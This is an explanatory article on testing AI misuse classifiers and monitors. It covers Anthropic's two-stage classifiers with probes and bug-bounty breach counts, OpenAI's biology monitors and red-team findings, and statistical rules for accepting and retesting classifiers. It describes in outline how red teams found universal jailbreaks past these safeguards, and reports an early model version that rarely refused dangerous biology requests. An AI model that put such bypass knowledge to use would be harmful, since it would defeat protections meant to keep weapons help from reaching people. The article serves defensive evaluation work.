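Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its AI model Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a set of written rules, the "constitution". An earlier version used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check Claude's answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It seemed harder to fool but cost 50 percent more to run.

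They then put a cheaper model in front of it, which passed about 10 percent of traffic to the stronger classifier. The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier. Most of that saving came from an updated version of the stronger classifier, which cut the cost threefold by itself and leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the first stage. The cheap model cost about a third as much to run as the stronger one on the same traffic, but because it processed all the traffic, it accounted for about 77 percent of the total cost.

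The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, which needs far less computation. While Claude writes an answer, it computes a large set of internal numbers for each word or word fragment. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and smooths the result over several fragments, so that one odd value does not raise an alarm. In an example with open models, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, the stronger classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores.

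With the probe, the system costs about 40 times less than the single classifier. Anthropic puts the added computing cost at roughly 1 percent of the cost of running one of its large models. The researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent, or about one in 110 of the exchanges passed on. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. This would be a serious fault if the probe made the final decision, but here its flags mostly lead to a second check.

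Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, and as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. The paper counts all queries, so the figure includes any real attacks that the system caught. The researchers' rebuilt version of the original system flagged only 0.073 percent, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

To look for misses, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for getting past the classifiers. Participants had eight forbidden questions. A serious breach was a method that got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The intervals in the last column treat every query as an independent trial:

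| System | Relative cost | Traffic flagged | Serious breaches | Red-team queries | Breaches per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

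Cunningham and colleagues write that the two-stage system's breach rate matches the single classifier's. The two estimates are almost identical, but they are based on 5 breaches and 2, so the two-stage system's true rate could be anywhere from a sixth of the single classifier's to ten times as high. Even the difference between the oldest system's 13 breaches and the newest system's 1 is weak evidence that the newest is harder to breach. If the two were equally easy to breach, the newest would do at least this well about 15 percent of the time.

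The real uncertainty is larger because the queries are not independent, since one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and because the conditions changed. For the two-stage systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, though the researchers argue that this matters little because the classifiers mostly determine how robust the whole system is.

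The compute figures are much more reliable than the breach counts. Using a cheap model as the first stage can save a great deal of computing, but the breach counts don't establish whether it made the system easier to get past.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's two-stage monitor has a different kind of first stage, a fast classifier that checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower model that reasons before answering checks whether the content could help someone make a biological weapon. This description comes from the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with ChatGPT agent. Cunningham and colleagues quote the same description of the first stage from OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.

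Recognising a topic is easier than recognising danger, so the first stage flags biology content and a stronger reasoning model can then dismiss the harmless questions. OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95 percent of biology content. In its test the classifier caught 96.0 percent, and 74 percent of what it flagged was about biology. The reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in its own test.

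The catch rate of the pair can't be calculated by multiplying the two models' catch rates, which would give about 80 percent, because OpenAI tested the models on different content. It tested the topic classifier on content that resembled ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels for what counted as biology. The resulting 96.0 percent measures how well the classifier recognises biology in general, and dangerous requests may be easier or harder to recognise. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases labelled by experts, including attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the resulting 83.8 percent is probably lower than the rate on ordinary dangerous requests. To find the catch rate of the pair, OpenAI would have to run both models on the same set of dangerous requests.

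If the topic classifier dropped 4 percent of dangerous requests, its miss rate would be eight times the message service's whole limit. That comparison is too harsh on OpenAI's system, because the AI model itself also refuses dangerous requests. In tests without the monitors, the model responded safely to 88 percent of challenging prompts from specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety.

A dangerous answer reaches the user only if both the model's own refusals and the monitors fail, so a test of the complete system can miss the failure of one layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from this autumn. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model with and without its safeguards. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one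 of SecureBio's tests, although earlier models had usually refused them. Every version with full safeguards refused them, so a test of the complete system would have shown no problem. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that resistance to attacks got worse in testing and that OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Backup layers therefore need to be tested separately as well as together. A two-stage classifier doesn't need the separate tests, because if either stage misses something, the pair misses it too.

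### What developers publish as their standard

OpenAI's 95 percent minimum for the topic classifier is a numerical acceptance rule, but it covers only recognising biology. OpenAI justifies the system as a whole with an argument rather than a number. It expects that someone would have to probe the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm. It considers the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized" mainly because general methods of attack are hard to find, users who try may lose their accounts, and it expects to discover and fix publicly known attacks.

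This kind of argument is reasonable for a classifier that people try to evade, because such a classifier has no stable miss rate. The argument would be easier to check if OpenAI also said how many hours of attack the system should withstand and how soon its staff should notice. The card mentions internal thresholds for biological risk but does not give them. Specialist testers made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the thresholds. In those cases, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after manual review that the content was allowed.

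Anthropic's paper is more exact about false alarms than about misses. The researchers set the stronger classifier in the two-stage system to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations when used alone, but they set the cheap model's threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming. That phrase could mean 95 percent or 99.9 percent, and a first stage that caught 95 percent would miss fifty times as many attacks as one that caught 99.9 percent.

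In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage from the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). (The six-week delay concerns the training of Anthropic's next model and is a separate measure, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.)

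An acceptance rule should lead to a product being held back when its classifier falls short, and this decision was costly. But the passage gives no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the verdict was *reject* or *not enough evidence*, or what result would allow the releases to resume.

### Using red-team hours in place of a miss rate

When red teams search for misses, a developer can set a minimum for how many hours of attack a serious breach should take. If breaches turn up at a steady rate, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to test cases. To show with 95 percent confidence that a breach takes at least 1,000 hours on average, red teams have to work for about 3,000 hours without finding one. If they find one, they need about 4,700 hours in total.

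Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's system with the probe and found one serious breach. By this rule, the result supports a claim of about 370 hours per breach. Ten people working full-time would put in 370 hours within a week. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and found three ways past some of the defences but none past all of them. That result supports a claim of only about 13 hours per breach.

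Hours of attackers' time are a better measure than queries. If a script doubles the number of queries by adding useless variations, breaches per query halve, even though the classifier is no harder to get past. But a steady rate of breaches per hour is a rough assumption, because attackers learn as they go, and it counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's. The one person who breached Anthropic's newest system needed 30 hours.

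The result also depends heavily on who is attacking. In the 569,000 queries against Anthropic's two-stage system without the probe, no participant in the reward programme found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal attacks, which work on most questions in a field, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. More hours from the original participants would have tightened the bound for people like them without showing what the experts could do.

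OpenAI gave testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute information that ordinary attackers lack, including the monitor's reasoning and the text of its rules. Over four rounds, the testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. A standard measured in hours of testing should therefore specify the attackers' skill, their tools and what they know about the system.

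Old attacks can also serve as a fixed test. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and the best probe let through roughly 1.4 percent of the attacks. They used only exchanges from people whose work had never gone into the training data, so that a classifier could not pass by recognising one person's habits. Developers can use such a test to reject a classifier that has got worse at stopping known attacks. The test does not measure the miss rate for new attacks, and the researchers warn that relying on a limited set of test cases may produce classifiers that do well only on that set.

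OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning concerns tests of the model's own behaviour, but it applies equally to a red team that finds no breach.

Red-teaming also doesn't replace an ordinary test on plainly worded dangerous requests. Some people who want help with a weapon will ask for it directly, and attackers working for a reward have little reason to send such requests once they know the classifier blocks them. A developer can set a tolerable miss rate for these requests and calculate a test size as the message service does. The developer also needs harmless traffic to measure false alarms.

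The time to a breach also doesn't measure how soon anyone would notice the attempts. OpenAI tested this separately by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every active attacker reached the queue for human review, and staff banned all their accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI can catch people who attack intensively for two days, but weaker evidence that it can catch someone who sends one probing question a week.

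## Retesting after a failure and choosing among many candidates

A vendor whose classifier fails will usually repair it and ask for another test. The service needs a rule for that retest before anyone sees the first result. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that a test with a preset threshold requires a defined process to follow after a failure.

Each retest after a failure gives a classifier another chance to pass by luck. At the message service, a candidate with a miss rate exactly at the 0.5 percent limit has a 5 percent chance of catching 598 random severe messages in a row. If the vendor gets ten attempts, each on new messages, the candidate has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once, even if the repairs between attempts change nothing.

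### Reactor software that fails its test

Littlewood and Wright worked out a different rule for the reactor shutdown software described earlier. The requirement was 99 percent confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A regulator would not license software with a known fault, so engineers had to repair whatever fault the test revealed. The rule works like this:

1. The software has to handle 4,602 demands without a failure.
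2. If it fails earlier, engineers repair the fault. The tester then looks up how many demands in total would give 99 percent confidence with one failure among them, which is 6,635.
3. The tester subtracts the demands already run, and the repaired software has to handle the remainder without a failure.
4. After a second failure the total rises to 8,402, and after a third to 10,041.

Suppose the first failure comes on demand 1,200. The repaired software then needs 5,435 more demands, according to the paper's table (the text has 5,335). If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it has run 3,700 in all and needs another 4,702.

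An early failure is worse news than a late one, so it makes the next test longer. The last column shows a stricter rule that the researchers preferred:

| First failure on demand | Further demands, first rule | Further demands, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Repeating the original test ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it can be less cautious than it sounds. If the software fails on the first demand and then handles 4,602 correctly, the full record is one failure in 4,603 demands, which gives about 94 percent confidence instead of 99. Under the first rule, repeating the original test is too lenient whenever the failure comes before demand 2,033.

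The position of the failure is informative only if the demands come in random order. In the reactor test, it was convenient to run them in batches by type, such as all the pipe breaks together. The tester then has to finish all 4,602 demands and count the failures, and one failure means running 2,033 more. A classifier can score 598 messages in minutes, so its tester will normally get the total number of failures at once too.

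Being 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 doesn't limit how high it could be in the remaining 1 percent of cases. Littlewood and Wright therefore also considered the stricter rule, which requires a 99 percent probability that the next 46 demands all succeed. This rule starts from the same 4,602 demands, but the total rises to 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two, so each failure adds roughly the length of the original test.

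The stricter rule also gives an unacceptable system less chance of passing through repeated attempts. Both rules are Bayesian: they start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the results. Neither sets a limit on how often an unacceptable system passes over many attempts. Suppose the repairs achieve nothing and the software stays at exactly 1 failure in 1,000. It has a 1 percent chance of passing the first test. Under the first rule, its chance of passing one of the first four tests is about 2.4 percent and keeps growing with more tests. Under the stricter rule, that chance stays below 1.1 percent however many times the engineers try again.

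Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. The researchers give the repair no credit because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the failure rate. They admit that the model is too optimistic in ignoring that a bad repair could make the software much worse. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers in the nuclear industry correct software that fails and retest it from scratch.

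### After retraining, earlier passes may count for nothing

A bad repair is a bigger worry for a classifier than for conventional software. A programmer can often fix a fault in conventional software by changing a few lines, but retraining a neural network can change all its weights, and therefore its answer to any message.

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) found in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that updated detectors of malicious phone apps missed up to 3 to 6 percent of the malware that their predecessors had detected. This could happen even when average performance improved. Their toy example shows why the average does not reveal these new misses. One update makes 1 correct answer in 10 wrong and another makes 3 wrong, but the second also corrects more wrong answers, so overall accuracy changes by the same amount.

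If the message service's classifier newly missed 3 percent of severe messages, that alone would be six times the limit. The malware figures may overstate the losses for a classifier that its vendor retrains on all its data, because the malware detectors learned from new apps with little or no access to the old ones. Adding a penalty for changing correct answers cut the losses by up to half.

The same thing happens with language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those, which is more than 5 percent in every pair. The rate may differ for a classifier, because flagging a message is a simpler task than writing a program.

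The researchers also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift in the probabilities the two versions assign. No sign worked best for every task and every update, and combining several rarely helped. A tester therefore cannot reliably tell which earlier passes still hold.

If a vendor retrains the candidate, the message service should give the new version no credit for messages that the old one caught, so it should not subtract those successes as the reactor rule does. The earlier failure should still count against the new version, because the same vendor built it, probably with much the same data and methods. Starting again as if that failure had not happened would be too generous.

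Earlier passes still count if the repair can only add flags, because everything flagged before is still flagged. This is the case if the vendor only lowers the threshold, or if the service runs the old and new versions together and flags a message when either one does. But if each version raises false alarms on a different 1 percent of harmless messages, the pair raises about 40,000 false alarms a year instead of 20,000.

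### The message that the candidate missed

Suppose a candidate misses 2 percent of severe messages, or about 12 of the 598. The vendor receives those 12, adds them to the training data and returns with a version that catches all 598. Its miss rate on new messages may still be close to 2 percent, because catching the 12 it was trained on is no evidence that it will catch messages the vendor has not seen.

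Removing the 12 missed messages and keeping the other 586 doesn't help, because the earlier version caught all 586. Even if retraining changed nothing, the candidate would be certain to pass. The service has to draw a new set for the estimate, which takes another three and a half months of severe messages.

The repaired misses can go into a *regression set*, a collection of old failures that every later version must catch. A single miss on this set is a good reason to reject the classifier, since the vendor already had the answer. Passing the set adds nothing to the estimate of the miss rate. Littlewood and Wright likewise separate regression testing, which would reveal a repair that had not worked, from the random demands, which measure reliability.

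A message that one vendor has seen can stay in the estimation set for another vendor that hasn't seen it. If the service removed it for everyone, the next candidate's test would be easier than real traffic.

In the US, a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can agree with the FDA in advance on modifications, including retraining, and on how it will test them. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommended comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. If the new version does not meet criteria fixed beforehand, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. It may test again if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the planned change.

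That exception is reasonable if, for example, a network fault cut half the messages short. But as with disputed labels, checking for faults only after a failure favours the candidate, so the message service should run the same technical checks before it opens any results.

The comparison with the original version guards against slow decline. If each update may be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, a classifier that starts with a miss rate of 0.2 percent could reach 0.7 percent after five approved updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this drift, called "bio-creep". It warns that testing every update at the same fixed error level gives no guarantee about the whole sequence, whether the comparison is with the current version or with the first. Requiring every version to have a miss rate of at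 most 0.5 percent would stop the step-by-step decline, but each extra test would still give a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

### Picking from twenty candidates

The same problem arises when many vendors apply at once. Suppose 20 candidates all miss 2 percent of severe messages, four times the limit, and the service tries each on a veto set of 100. Each one has a 13 percent chance of missing nothing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

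1 − (1 − 0.98^100)^20 = 94 percent

On average, between two and three will pass. The veto set correctly rejects the other 17 or so, but a manager who sees only the clean results of those that passed may think the service has found a good classifier.

To keep the chance of accepting any bad candidate at 5 percent, the tester can divide the 5 percent by the number of candidates, a method called the *Bonferroni correction*. With 20 candidates, one exactly at the limit may have only a 0.25 percent chance of passing. A test that allows no misses then needs ln(0.0025) / ln(0.995) severe messages, which rounds up to 1,196. This is twice the original 598, because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared.

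| Candidates | Severe messages needed | Months of messages | Chance that a candidate missing 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598 | 3.6 | 55% |
| 2 | 736 | 4.4 | 48% |
| 5 | 919 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1,196 | 7.2 | 30% |
| 100 | 1,517 | 9.1 | 22% |

All the candidates can share the same test messages. The number of messages needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, so considering 100 candidates instead of 20 takes only 321 more messages. The longer test mostly hurts good candidates, because it gives them more chances to miss a message.

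The correction holds even if the candidates make related mistakes, but it may be stricter than necessary. If all 20 were built on the same language model and missed exactly the same messages, either all would pass the veto set or none would, and the chance of a wrong acceptance would be 13 percent instead of 94 percent. The ordinary 598 messages would then be enough for all 20. Since the service doesn't know how similar the candidates are, it should use the full correction unless it can show that a weaker one is safe.

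The service can use fewer severe messages by choosing on one set and testing on another. It picks a single finalist using its veto set of 100, by whatever criteria it likes, and then runs only that finalist on 598 new messages. No correction is needed because the new messages played no part in the choice. This takes 698 severe messages instead of 1,196, and a finalist that misses 0.1 percent of them has a 55 percent chance of passing instead of 30 percent. Testing the runner-up if the finalist fails counts as a second attempt, so a service that wants that option should plan for two attempts from the start, with 736 messages in each test.

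The count must include every version that anyone tried on the acceptance messages, even if the vendor withdrew it. It excludes versions that the vendor tried only on its own data.

### Thresholds chosen after the results

Choosing a threshold after the test is also choosing among candidates, because each threshold produces a different candidate. The 5 percent guarantee still holds with one classifier and one threshold, as in the age checks, so a vendor who fails by one message and lowers the threshold to catch it does not need a second test for misses. The service does have to measure false alarms again.

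This stops working when the vendor can adjust more settings. Suppose the vendor sets a separate threshold for each of 20 equally common kinds of severe message. Each kind has about 30 test cases, and the vendor sets each threshold just low enough to catch all of them. The next message of that kind has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring lower than all 30 and being missed. The average miss rate in use would therefore be about 3.2 percent, even though the classifier caught every severe message in the test. With one threshold for all 598 messages, it would have been about 0.17 percent.

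Comparing vendors this way has a similar effect. If 20 vendors each adjust their threshold to catch the same 598 messages and the service picks the classifier with the fewest false alarms, the service will tend to favour one whose worst mistakes happen not to be in the set. The 1,196 messages from the table would also be enough to allow for choosing among 20 vendors.

### Using the same test set again

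New severe messages are so scarce that the service will want to reuse old ones. But the results of each test leak information about the test set to the vendor. A vendor who learns only the number of misses can submit two versions that differ on one kind of message and see which scores better. After enough rounds, the classifier fits the test set better than it fits real traffic, even if nobody at the vendor has read any of the test messages.

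In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, limit what the developer learns about the test data by reporting only whether each version passed. Because each test has two possible results, the developer's possible next steps form a branching tree, with at most 31 different versions over five rounds and 1,023 over ten. Correcting for every version in the tree covers any strategy the developer might use. For 31 versions, the message service would need 1,283 severe messages.

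The researchers consider this correction too conservative, because most updates resemble each other and many are improvements. Their procedures pass the error allowance from an approved update on to later ones and account for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, the procedures approved substantially more good updates while controlling the risk of approving a bad one.

Their developer keeps submitting updates after an approval, but the message service can stop at the first pass, which makes its problem easier. The vendor gets another attempt only if every earlier one failed, so only one sequence of results can lead to each attempt, and five attempts count as five candidates. A single secret set of 919 severe messages is enough for all five. Five separate sets of that size would use 4,595 severe messages, more than two years' worth.

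The drawback of reporting only "fail" is that the vendor doesn't learn what to fix. The service could keep a separate set of messages for diagnosis, which vendors may study freely. If it reveals a message from the secret set, it should draw a new secret set before that vendor's next attempt.

The FDA discourages reuse in its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans. For manufacturers who want to reuse test data anyway, it recommends these controls:

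- Draw each test at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, and retire cases from outdated equipment.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times anyone may use a case.
- Keep developers away from the cases and give them only summary results.
- Log every use of the data, including results that nobody reported to the agency.

It also recommends reporting results separately for cases used in earlier tests and for new cases. A classifier that does much better on the old cases has probably become tuned to them. The message service could make half of its 598 test messages new. A candidate that caught every message in the old half but still missed 1 percent of other severe messages would have a 95 percent chance of missing at least one of the 299 new ones.

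### When a candidate has to pass many tests

A developer may also release only the candidates that pass every test in a suite. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how this affects good and bad models. The main example has 1,000 bad candidates and 10 good ones. A bad candidate has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test, and a good one has a 5 percent chance of failing it. The aim is for 99 percent of the models that pass the suite to be good.

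Pollanen's 30 percent "miss rate" is the chance that a test fails to catch a bad model, not the share of severe cases that a classifier leaves unflagged.

If the tests err independently, eight are enough. A bad model then passes all of them about 7 times in 100,000. But tests often share blind spots, and a flaw that one test overlooks is likely to escape similar tests too. The model represents this with a correlation between a candidate's underlying scores on different tests, separately among good models and among bad ones:

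| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good models that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | under 10% |

These results come from a mathematical model with assumed error rates, and nobody has measured them on real release tests. The general pattern is believable, though. Each added test of the same kind removes fewer bad models than the one before and creates another chance to reject a good one.

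If the tests were independent, a developer could do much better by allowing some failures. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 would meet the 99 percent target and keep nearly every good model. If the correlation between tests is 0.1, the developer has to require 19 passes out of 20, which keeps 74 percent of good models. At a correlation of 0.3, no rule that uses 40 or fewer tests meets the target.

This leniency applies only when several imperfect tests measure the same quality. A requirement that is mandatory in its own right needs a separate check that every candidate must pass. At the message service, the limits on severe misses and on false alarms are both mandatory in this way.

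A wrong guess about the correlation can matter more than the choice of rule. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 versions of a model, 10 of them good, and releases those that pass all 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, about 94 percent of the released versions are good on average, but if it is 0.4, only 62 percent are.

A developer could avoid the assumption by running the suite on models already known to be good or bad and counting how many bad ones pass. Suppose the developer chooses among 20 rules and wants one that keeps at least 30 percent of good models. Certifying the 99 percent target would then take about 221,000 bad models, and none of them could pass. No developer is likely to have that many independent examples. The message service is better off collecting 1,196 severe messages and counting each candidate's misses directly.
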